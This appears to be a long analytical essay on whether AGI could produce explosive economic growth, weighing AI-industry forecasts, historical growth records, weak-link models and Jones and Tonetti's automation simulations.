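This is a level effect, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. A hundredfold rise would mean growth of about 31% a year if it took 17 years, and just under 10% a year if it took 50. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the least robust of their three. It assumes a practically unlimited supply of machine labour, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million AI workers.

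Models differ widely in how much growth they predict from partial automation. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper, describes a simulation in which growth passes 30% once machines do about 50% to 70% of tasks. In Latham-Proença's calculator, automating half of the work that people now do raises growth to 7.7%, and automating three-quarters raises it to 12.1%. Part of the difference arises because the calculator uses a benchmark of 18% growth for full automation, so it can't reach 30%. Epoch AI also calls some of its own simulated results far too aggressive to be plausible. But in both models, automating most work, including physical work, raises growth beyond the mild range.

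### What the believers predict

Moll and Imas quote several predictions from people who work or have worked in AI companies. Amodei says AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark.

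Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year. His words would also fit an economy that doubled twice in the decade, which requires only about 15% a year and would put him close to Amodei. Amodei and Aschenbrenner are also closer than they look. In the table of growth rates, the gap between them depends on whether machines produce $1 or $1.75 a year per dollar of capital, which nobody can measure yet because the machines don't exist.

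In October 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that the American economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030 (Financial Express, *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*). The figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). In that scenario AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, firms adopt it extremely quickly, and growth reaches 15%. The scenario is not a forecast, and Clark granted that the figure sounds far-fetched.

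The scenario excludes advances in robotics. Musk responded that 15% growth would come once humanoid robots went into mass production, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap*, so he seems to think AI on computers wouldn't be enough to produce it. In the scenario, output in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. Much of that is probably a one-time gain from handing knowledge work over to AI, so 15% growth in 2030 wouldn't by itself imply 15% growth in 2040.

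These predictions are weak evidence on their own. The people who make them know more than most economists about what AI will soon be able to do, but no more about how quickly a country can build factories. Several also work for companies that benefit when investors expect a boom.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious in their paper than they sounded in the 2025 interview, and more cautious than the company figures. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not to occur by the century's end. They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but say high confidence is unwarranted because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They report that Davidson tentatively put the probability at 30%, given a similar condition.

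Erdil and Besiroglu reached this view after considering nine objections. They judge it unlikely that explosive growth would fail because of regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that firms can't trust to do as they intend, or faulty GDP statistics. They judge it very unlikely that it would fail because research is too hard, because people prefer human-made goods, because earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, or because of the laws of physics. These judgments are compatible with only an even chance of explosive growth because small risks add up. If each of the first five objections had a 15% chance of being decisive and each of the last four had 5%, and all were independent, there would be a 36% chance that none was decisive. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to hold or fail together, which raises the figure.

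The timing and the threshold both matter when applying their verdict to the 2030s. If AGI arrived in 2035, growth could stay mild for decades and still become explosive before 2100. Growth can also fall well short of explosive without being mild. They give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, which wouldn't count as explosive by their definition but would still average about 12% growth a year.

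### Clancy's objections and Besiroglu's replies

In 2023 Besiroglu debated the question in Asterisk with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI could automate the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that on growth near the low end of the definition. He pointed out that ten years of 20% growth would produce roughly as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2%. He still thought AI would very likely speed up growth to some extent.

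Clancy's main reason was what he called "a billion little bottlenecks." Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and an AI that has to learn a job by doing it may learn no faster than an apprentice. Much of the economy needs permits, licences or scarce materials. Some intelligence also goes into contests that add nothing to total output, as when two rival firms both buy better advertising or patent lawyers. He expected different obstacles to slow different sectors, and didn't think any single one would prevent explosive growth. He also expected the sectors without obstacles to shrink as a share of GDP, much as Moll and Imas argue.

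Besiroglu replied that with a thousand times more thought going into research, people would find ways around many of the delays. An engineering team could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some tests altogether. This is convincing for rockets but less so for medicine, since a trial can't show in a month what a drug does over ten years, even with a hundred thousand patients. He also argued that a shortage would block growth only if the resource was vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and couldn't be increased tenfold with great effort. Few materials seem likely to meet all three conditions. Clancy fairly found many of the replies speculative, but his own forecast that new obstacles would keep appearing is speculative too.

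They also disagreed about what past automation shows. Clancy used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology requires completing every task on a long list. Each task takes 1% more work every year, because invention gets harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can help with the rest, which offsets the extra work. Growth then stays at 2%, however many tasks machines have already taken over. It speeds up only if automation speeds up or machines take over every task.

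Besiroglu accepted most of this but expected the pace to increase. Engineers used to automate one small part of production at a time, and each step required expensive changes elsewhere. An AI that could do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once. The computation used to train AI systems had also grown about 100-million-fold in a decade, so he thought it would take at most a few decades to go from enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90%. Clancy answered that this increase hadn't yet sped up economic growth. That was true, but the AI of 2023 could do few jobs from start to finish, so it was weak evidence of what AGI would do.

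Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks would attract investment in automating them, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as machines make everything else cheap. Clancy said that this incentive had existed for a century, during which wages and research spending rose but the growth rate didn't. By the end, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to between 25% and 75%, and Clancy hadn't changed his.

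Clancy's model also gives an idea of how fast automation would have to be to transform the economy. Suppose invention keeps getting harder by 1% a year, but machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth would then reach about 3% after ten years and 4.6% after twenty, which is still mild. If machines took over 10% a year instead, growth would reach about 5% after ten years and 13% after twenty. These figures leave out whatever the machines add to output directly, so actual growth would be somewhat faster. With AGI, the pace of automation would depend on how quickly people let it do the intellectual tasks and on how many of the other tasks require manual work.

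## What past technologies and past accelerations suggest

Both camps appeal to history, and they reach opposite conclusions largely because they start at different dates. Since 1870, income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 2% a year through a series of major inventions. But over the roughly ten thousand years since farming began, growth in the world economy has risen from almost nothing to about 3% a year.

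### A century and a half at 2%

American income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, or about 2% a year, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Over that period, Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) pointed out in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that none of these technologies took the economy far from its 2% trend.

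The most striking example in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is computing. He notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, a doubling roughly every two years for half a century. Productivity has risen far less, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test. The editor who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2026) asks whether anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have expected growth to stay at 2%. Probably few would have, and people could overestimate AI's effect on growth in the same way.

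Jones also looked at the share of national income spent on the use of computers. It rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s but has since fallen to about 2%, because prices fell faster than the quantity of computing rose. A chart in his 2026 slides shows a somewhat higher share, but he draws the same lesson.

Computers could have contributed a lot to growth despite their small share of income. If the computing power used in the economy grew by 40% a year and received 2.5% of income, then under standard growth accounting it contributed one percentage point of growth a year. Transistor counts surely overstate how much more useful computers became, but even half a point would be a lot for a single technology. Computing could therefore have supplied a good part of the 2% growth without ever raising the rate above 2%.

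The 2% is an average, and growth has differed from it for a decade at a time. In official figures, American output per person grew by about 3% a year in the 1960s and 0.8% in the 2000s. The economist Syverson (2026) writes that earlier general-purpose technologies (those used across most of the economy, such as electricity) sped up productivity growth. He and Jones can both be right if each speed-up faded. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) describes growth as a series of long waves in which such technologies emerge, spread and run out. It notes that output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but only 1.6% afterwards. AI could therefore raise growth to 3% for ten years, and growth would still be within its historical range.

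### Was each invention needed to keep growth at 2%?

Jones explains the steady growth much as Karpathy does. Ideas get harder to find, so each big invention kept growth going only for a while, and AI may be the next such invention.

The economist Thomas Philippon, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, reaches a similar result from a different account of growth. He finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Suppose an economy with an income of 100 adds 2 every year. It grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once its income reaches 200. If a new technology then doubles the yearly addition to 4, growth returns to 2%, and the change would not be visible on Jones's chart. Philippon finds one such change in American productivity over 130 years, in about 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. This supports the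 argument in the case of electricity but not in the case of computers, for which he finds no break.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that total factor productivity in American businesses would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, even with the machines already in use improving at their actual pace. A firm gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because the machine costs about as much as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do.

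The 87% figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in which years, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". The figure is still good evidence that growth depended on machines continuing to take over new tasks. But it doesn't show that growth would have stayed at 2% if machines had taken over tasks faster.

It would also be an odd coincidence if every great invention had arrived at the right time, and been the right size, to keep growth at the same rate. Jones's own theory better explains the roughly steady growth in income by attributing it to steady growth in the number of researchers, whose work produced electricity and the transistor, among other things. AGI would also be a product of research, but it would greatly enlarge the research workforce, which none of the earlier inventions did.

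Jones's partial answer to this is that many earlier technologies took over some of the work of research, for instance through better scientific instruments, and the growth rate still didn't change. Baily and Kane (2026) call such technologies "inventions in the method of invention" and find suggestive evidence that generative AI is one. So there is plenty of precedent for AI that speeds up parts of research while people do the rest, and growth stayed at 2% in those cases. But no earlier technology did nearly all the intellectual work of research.

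The number of cases is also small. If six general-purpose technologies had arrived since 1870, each with a one-in-five chance of permanently raising the growth rate, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that none of them did. The choice of starting date also makes the rate look more constant than it is. Income per person grew by only 1.06% a year between 1790 and 1820, according to *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, so the 2% rate was the result of an acceleration.

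Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth beyond the 2% trend. In San Francisco, he described another fifty years of 2% growth as the worst case.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Growth looks very different over a longer period. The table's row for the time before farming uses population estimates from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and assumes that income per person didn't change. The other rows use figures from *The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter by the economist Brad DeLong.

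| Period | World population, growth per year | Income per person, growth per year | World output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 0.003% | about 0 | 0.003% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1500 | 0.07% | 0.005% | 0.07% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.6% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1900–2000 | 1.3% | 2% | 3.3% |

Kremer explained the acceleration by the same loop between population and ideas that Davidson describes. The loop implies that population grows faster as it gets larger, which roughly fits Kremer's data until the second half of the twentieth century. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people developed technology faster.

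Before 1500, almost all economic growth came from population growth. Farming multiplied the world's output but left the typical person about as poor as before. If AGI also raised output by adding workers, most of those workers would be machines, so output could grow very quickly without more people to share it. Income per person would then rise almost as fast as output, apart from what went into building more machines.

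In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a curve to two million years of economic estimates and concluded that growth had come in three modes. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every 6 to 15 years under industry. If growth sped up again by as much as it did in the earlier transitions, the economy would double every couple of weeks.

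That extrapolation rests on only two transitions, and the model's other estimates have been poor. In the version Hanson preferred, industry has an underlying growth rate of more than 11% a year and starts to dominate the world economy in 2020, but world growth has stayed near 3%. He also used the two earlier growth modes to estimate when the next would begin, and got 1976 and 1996. Both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000.

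Davidson describes the same history as a smoother curve. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extrapolation has it reaching 30% within a few decades. One simple curve that fits the data well goes to infinity in 2047. Hanson's best fit of a similar curve went to infinity in 2004, which suggests that such dates are unreliable. Growth has also stopped accelerating. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: 100 years for the doubling that ended in 1860, 15 years for the one that ended in 1975, and 20 years for the next. Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates, which broke the feedback loop between population and ideas.

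### How much the ancient figures can bear

The most thorough critique of the long-run argument, Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Estimates of income are no better. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Asterisk's *GDP*, called Angus Maddison's widely used pre-1820 figures "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages." Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend and thinks it could just as well have been a one-off event.

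David Roodman, who built the curve that Davidson uses, replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested too strict a version of the claim. Roodman's model is roughly:

growth rate = constant × (world output)^B

Growth is steady if B is zero and accelerates if B is any higher. If B is one, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, which is the pattern Kremer found for population. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that growth clearly speeds up in the best data, which start in 1500, and that discarding the ancient figures removes evidence against a smooth acceleration as well as evidence for it.

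Both replies are reasonable, but they don't justify the extrapolation. When Roodman fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that world output would be as high as it was by 1820. He concedes that growth may well have accelerated in bursts, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all the bursts are over. Without the ancient figures, only one well-documented acceleration remains, from about 1500 to the mid-twentieth century.

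Even that acceleration was slow. In British data, Philippon finds that growth in income per person first became positive between 1650 and 1700 and sped up again around 1830. Britain thus took well over a century to go from its first sustained growth to this faster growth. Although the Industrial Revolution is the best precedent for a tenfold rise in the growth rate, it was too gradual to be a good precedent for such a rise within ten years.

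### Ten per cent a year in East Asia

Other economies have since grown faster than Britain's did. China's grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1980, and Japan's and South Korea's grew almost as fast in their best years. Growth of 10% a year for thirty years multiplies output about seventeenfold, roughly as much as American income per person grew between 1870 and 2014.

These cases show that a society can physically reorganise itself fast enough for double-digit growth, contrary to one common argument. Within a generation, East Asian countries moved hundreds of millions of people from farms to cities, and built the factories, ports, railways and power stations to employ them. Growth reached 10% even though construction, training and politics took time there too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that 30% growth is unprecedented, even for developing countries that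 are catching up.

The same cases are little guide to how fast new technology can appear. A Korean steel firm in the 1970s could buy equipment that already worked and hire engineers who knew how to run it. East Asian firms could also sell to much richer customers abroad and recruit farm workers who produced far more in a factory. AGI would put the United States in a comparable position only if automated research produced a large stock of useful designs that nobody had yet built. In that case, the East Asian record suggests that a rich country could grow at something like 10% a year by putting those designs to use, if it were willing to invest and build as East Asia did.

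### What each record implies for AGI

The record of 2% growth is a good guide to AI that people supervise, because every technology in that record also left most of the thinking to people. Someone who expects that kind of AI in the 2030s has good historical grounds to expect ordinary growth, perhaps with a faster decade. The record is a weaker guide to AGI that does nearly all intellectual work, and weaker still to AGI with capable robots.

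The long-run record is a good reason not to assume that growth will always stay near 2%, but it isn't enough to predict when the next acceleration will come or how large it will be. Davidson suggests giving more weight to the steady modern trend when forecasting the near future, and more to the long acceleration when forecasting the distant future. On that approach, a forecast based only on history would put growth in the late 2030s near 2%, with some chance of much faster growth. AGI would be a strong reason to raise that forecast, because the number of workers would once again increase as output grew. How far to raise it depends mostly on how much essential work would still depend on people.

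## How far the work left to people would hold back output

A company that sells phones has to design, manufacture and advertise them, get them into shops and help customers. Jones uses the iPhone to show that failing at any one of these steps can destroy much of a product's value. Suppose each step can handle 100 million phones a year, and AI then makes design, advertising and customer service almost free. The company might charge more for a better design, but it will still sell only about 100 million phones, because its factories and shops can't handle more.

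The factories and shops in this example are weak links, meaning essential tasks that other tasks can't easily replace. The slowest weak link limits total output. The economist Michael Kremer developed this idea in 1993 as the O-ring theory. According to Conversable Economist, it was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the quality of the other parts couldn't make up for that.

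How much a weak link holds back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, extra design adds nothing to output without extra factories. At σ = 1, enough extra design could make up for any shortage of factories, as long as there were some. Between zero and one, extra design helps less and less, and even an unlimited amount would raise output by only a limited amount.

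Weak links also explain why spending shifts towards the sectors that improve slowly, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two hundred years ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay or they would find other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Jones describes growth as constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

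Suppose half of all spending goes to things machines make and half to things people do. The machines produce 10% more each year, people produce no more than before, and σ is 0.3. The economy grows by about 5% in the first year. After ten years, machine-made things account for only a tenth of spending, and growth has slowed to about 1% a year. Output never rises more than 35% above its starting level, however long the machines keep improving.

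### What unlimited thinking would add

Jones and Tonetti, who estimated how much past growth came from automation, also asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the gain can be calculated as it would be for a journey. If a leg that takes a third of the time becomes instantaneous, the traveller can make 50% more trips in the same total time. In version 0.4 of their paper, from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which lowers the exponent to about 0.43 and makes the gains smaller.

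Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 0.9%. If all cognitive work earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP, making it unlimited would raise output by 19%. That would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, or about 0.9 if spread over twenty. On this calculation, even an AGI that did all intellectual work for free would cause only a mild, temporary acceleration.

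The formula also implies that AI could produce most of this gain without being anywhere near infinitely productive. Doubling the amount of cognitive work would raise output by 14%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by almost the full 19%. Further increases would add little because the supply of everything else would limit output.

The gains become much larger when few weak links remain. With 20 equal links and σ at 0.3, making 17 of them infinitely strong would raise output to about 2.3 times its old level, a larger gain than Jones suggests when he remarks in his slides that such a change can have modest effects. Making 19 of them infinitely strong would raise output to 3.6 times its old level. This is why Jones thinks growth would accelerate only once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. It is also why an AGI confined to computers looks much less important in this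 framework than one with capable robots.

### Workers and capital don't stay put

The 19% figure is calculated as if nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere and nobody invests the additional income in more machines or buildings. Jones and Tonetti also state in their January 2026 slides that the calculation keeps the set of automated tasks fixed and leaves out any effect on the production of ideas.

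Allowing workers to move and capital to grow makes a large difference. Suppose cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each receive a third of income, and σ is still 0.3. The growth rates in this table include the usual 2% a year.

| What happens | Output compared with its old path | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software becomes unlimited | 1.01 times | 2.1% | 2.0% |
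| Cognitive labour becomes unlimited | 1.19 times | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Freed workers also double physical labour | 1.48 times | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Capital also doubles | 2.4 times | 11.2% | 6.5% |

The last two rows are based on generous assumptions. Office workers earn more than average, so there are fewer of them than their share of income suggests, and most accountants who switched to roofing would do it poorly at first. To double relative to its usual path, capital would have to grow about 7 percentage points a year faster than normal for ten years, or 3.5 points faster for twenty. Twenty years seems more realistic for both changes. Growth would then be roughly 4% to 6.5% a year, close to the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline.

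Whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks also explains much of the disagreement between Jones and Tonetti and those who expect explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu gave an example in which people keep 10% of tasks, machines do the rest almost without limit, and output rises a hundredfold. The same kind of equation gives that result if people did every task to begin with, σ is 0.5, and all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. If they stay idle, output rises only tenfold. With σ at 0.3, output rises 27-fold if the workers move and 2.7-fold if they don't.

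People change occupations over a decade or two, as they did when farming mechanised, so assuming that displaced workers stay idle is too pessimistic for a forecast of that length. But output can rise a hundredfold only if the remaining jobs absorb ten times as many workers and the newcomers are at least as productive as the people already there. That seems too optimistic for surgery and many other jobs that would be hard to automate.

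### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti relax most of these restrictions in a model that runs forward from 2020. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and part of the extra output pays for research that improves the machines.

They run the model at two speeds. In the slow simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is their estimate for American businesses since 1950. In version 0.4, growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

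In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060 and the model breaks down.

The calendar dates are already wrong, because the fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate. The 6% and 10% figures are better read as the growth rates ten and twenty years after machines everywhere start improving like computers. If AGI started this improvement in 2035, growth would be about 6% in 2045.

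In the slow simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people keep some essential tasks it falls towards half a per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Whether some human work can never be automated is therefore nearly irrelevant to the 2030s, when the speed of automation matters much more.

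Their equations provide a rule for how much speed matters. If labour's share of income stays constant and capital keeps pace, growth in income per person is roughly:

0.5% + 1.4 × (percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year)

In American businesses that percentage has averaged about 1.7, which gives growth of 2.9%. Jones and Tonetti subtract another 0.6 points for a drag in the historical data, such as firms using resources less efficiently, and the result is close to actual growth. The fast simulation starts with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining tasks a year.

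If adopted quickly, AGI could automate tasks faster than even the fast simulation assumes. If cognitive work makes up half of what people now do, and machines took it all over within ten years, they would take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year. The rule then gives growth of about 10% a year. If automating that work took twenty years, growth would be about 5.5%. Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore compatible with double-digit growth for a decade. They expect slow growth mainly because they assume that automation will speed up only gradually from its historical pace.

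They describe the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of both. In his journal article, which looks 25 to 30 years ahead, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after the article was in proof.

### Which version, and which σ

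Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper several times, and the numbers change enough that a quoted figure needs a date.

| Version | σ | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour | Slow simulation: income above trend in 2060 | Fast simulation: growth around 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 50% | 19% | none |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 19% | 13% | nearly 10% |
| May 2026 and later | 0.2 | 11% | 15% | 13% |

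The January results come from Jones and Tonetti's version 0.3 and its accompanying slides. The simulation results in the bottom row come from Jones's May 2026 slides. Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak, reports the 0.2, and putting that value into the formula gives the 11%.

Jones and Tonetti released the newest version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026. It seems to keep the lower σ of 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes the working paper as finding that output would fall by 68% if tasks worth 1% of GDP became ten times less productive. A σ of 0.2 implies a fall of that size, while 0.3 implies about 39%.

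A lower σ makes it harder for growth to accelerate in the model. Yet the fast simulation became faster between March and May, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

Jones and Tonetti choose σ partly from other economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. These estimates are 0.3 in one review of the literature, 0.4 to 0.5 in another study, and 0.5 to 0.7 in a third. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because they partly reflect firms automating whole tasks, which their model counts separately. The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests that σ is below one. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper.

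This is good evidence that σ is below one but poor evidence for any particular value, and the value matters a great deal. At σ = 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour would more than triple output. The studies also measure how well capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, whereas the effect of AGI depends on how well abundant cognitive labour can replace physical work and materials. Better plans can save a builder hours of work and tonnes of concrete, and better diagnosis can make an operation unnecessary, but a broken leg still needs physical treatment. The estimates don't show whether σ for this kind of substitution is nearer 0.2 or 0.7.

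### Asking ChatGPT what machines took over

The history behind the simulations is even less certain. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT instead.

They first asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that were essential to an industry both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. They averaged the answers and concluded that machines did about a third of the tasks in American businesses in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

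Every task on the list counts equally, so the result depends on how ChatGPT divides up the work. It might count managing a factory as one task or twenty. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They used Google's Gemini as a check and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

They also tested how far their conclusions depend on the two doubtful numbers. In the March version, they estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 depended on new automation. The share is more than half at every σ they tried. It is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5. A share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

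Halving ChatGPT's automation rate has a much larger effect. The estimated gap between how quickly machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so automation might explain almost none of the growth. In the slow simulation, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth gradually approaches 19% a year at the original rate. Halving that rate would leave long-run growth near 1% a year, according to Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula.

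These tests make the simulations less reliable as forecasts, but they don't affect the formula for unlimited tasks, which uses only today's spending shares and a value for σ, and no data from ChatGPT.

### Getting around the weak links

Coey's most important objection to the January version, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that research in the model improves machines generally and cannot be directed at the tasks that hold back output. Besiroglu likewise expected bottlenecks to attract investment in automating them.

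Clancy's reply to Besiroglu also applies to Coey. The incentive has long existed, so the historical pace of about 2% a year already reflects it. But AGI would let firms aim far more research at these tasks. The model is also generous in assuming that every new idea improves the machines for all the tasks they can do, however unrelated.

Firms can also get around a weak link by reorganising work so that the task is no longer needed. Online shops, for example, don't need a person or a robot to stand behind a counter. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing them, so a tractor with satellite guidance is a new way to till the soil. They also tried a version in which new products brought new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

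However, reorganisation doesn't always reduce the need for people. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when some of a job's tasks disappear, the remaining ones may expand and new ones may emerge. Reading scans, for example, is only part of a radiologist's job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but according to Jones there are now more of them, and they earn more.

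Coey also doubts that data from the past forty or more years can describe an economy with AI. AI might, for instance, help scientists find and combine earlier work. This objection is hard to answer because, as Besiroglu argued, AGI could take over many tasks at once. Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model" and concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

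His proposal to add digital workers would change the model less than it seems to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine already replaces a person completely at any task where it is cheaper, and firms can already buy more machines. A digital worker would be a machine that becomes cheaper than people at thousands of tasks within a few years. That would mean a much higher automation rate, and the rule above gives the growth that would result.

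### When no weak link is human

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He accepts that weak links will exist after 2030 but expects few of them to be human. He thinks σ will then stop mattering, because the remaining shortages will be of things that investment can increase, such as energy. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

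He is right that growth would no longer depend on slowly improving people, but σ would still matter. In the illustration with three equal shares, suppose machines also did all the physical work, at negligible cost. With σ at 0.3 and the same amount of capital, output would rise by 60%. After that, doubling the capital would double output.

The American economy now produces about 40 cents a year per dollar of capital, so it would then produce about 64 cents. If it invested 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wore out each year, it would grow by nearly 8% a year. With σ at 0.2 it would grow by 5.5%, and with σ at 0.5 by 19%. To grow by 30% a year with σ at 0.3, it would have to invest more than half its output, or technology would have to improve quickly.

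This calculation leaves out the cost of the robots, which would lower growth, and any improvement in machines, which would raise it. It still suggests that removing people from every weak link would probably push growth beyond the mild range, but that reaching 30% growth would take considerably more.

People might also keep some work without holding back output. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which adds something but isn't needed for growth. He argues that if AGI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps expanding, machines will take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work while output grows along with computing power.

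Football fans may always want human players, but a shortage of good players doesn't slow steel production. A shortage of electricians could hold back output, because factories and data centres need them for rewiring. The number of tasks that people still do is therefore a poor guide to growth unless the tasks that other production depends on are counted separately. Restrepo's argument applies to AGI that can also do physical work. An AGI confined to computers would leave electricians, builders and miners as bottlenecks, at least at first.

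### Checking the machines' work

People could remain a lasting bottleneck even in intellectual work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once AI agents can do almost anything measurable, growth will depend on how much of their work people can check. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the results falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience, and some mistakes take years to come to light.

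They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Checking a bridge design or a ten-year business plan takes far longer. They also expect skilled checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work stops training the experts it will later need. Using AI to check AI could give false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors.

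The formula for weak links gives a rough estimate of how much the need for checking would reduce output. Suppose every office worker became a checker, and checking took a tenth as long as doing the work. The supply of cognitive work could rise tenfold, which would give nearly all of the 19% gain in output at σ = 0.3. If checking took half as long as doing the work, the supply would only double, but output would still rise by 14%. The larger loss is that none of these people would be free to do physical work, so the gain would not rise to 48%.

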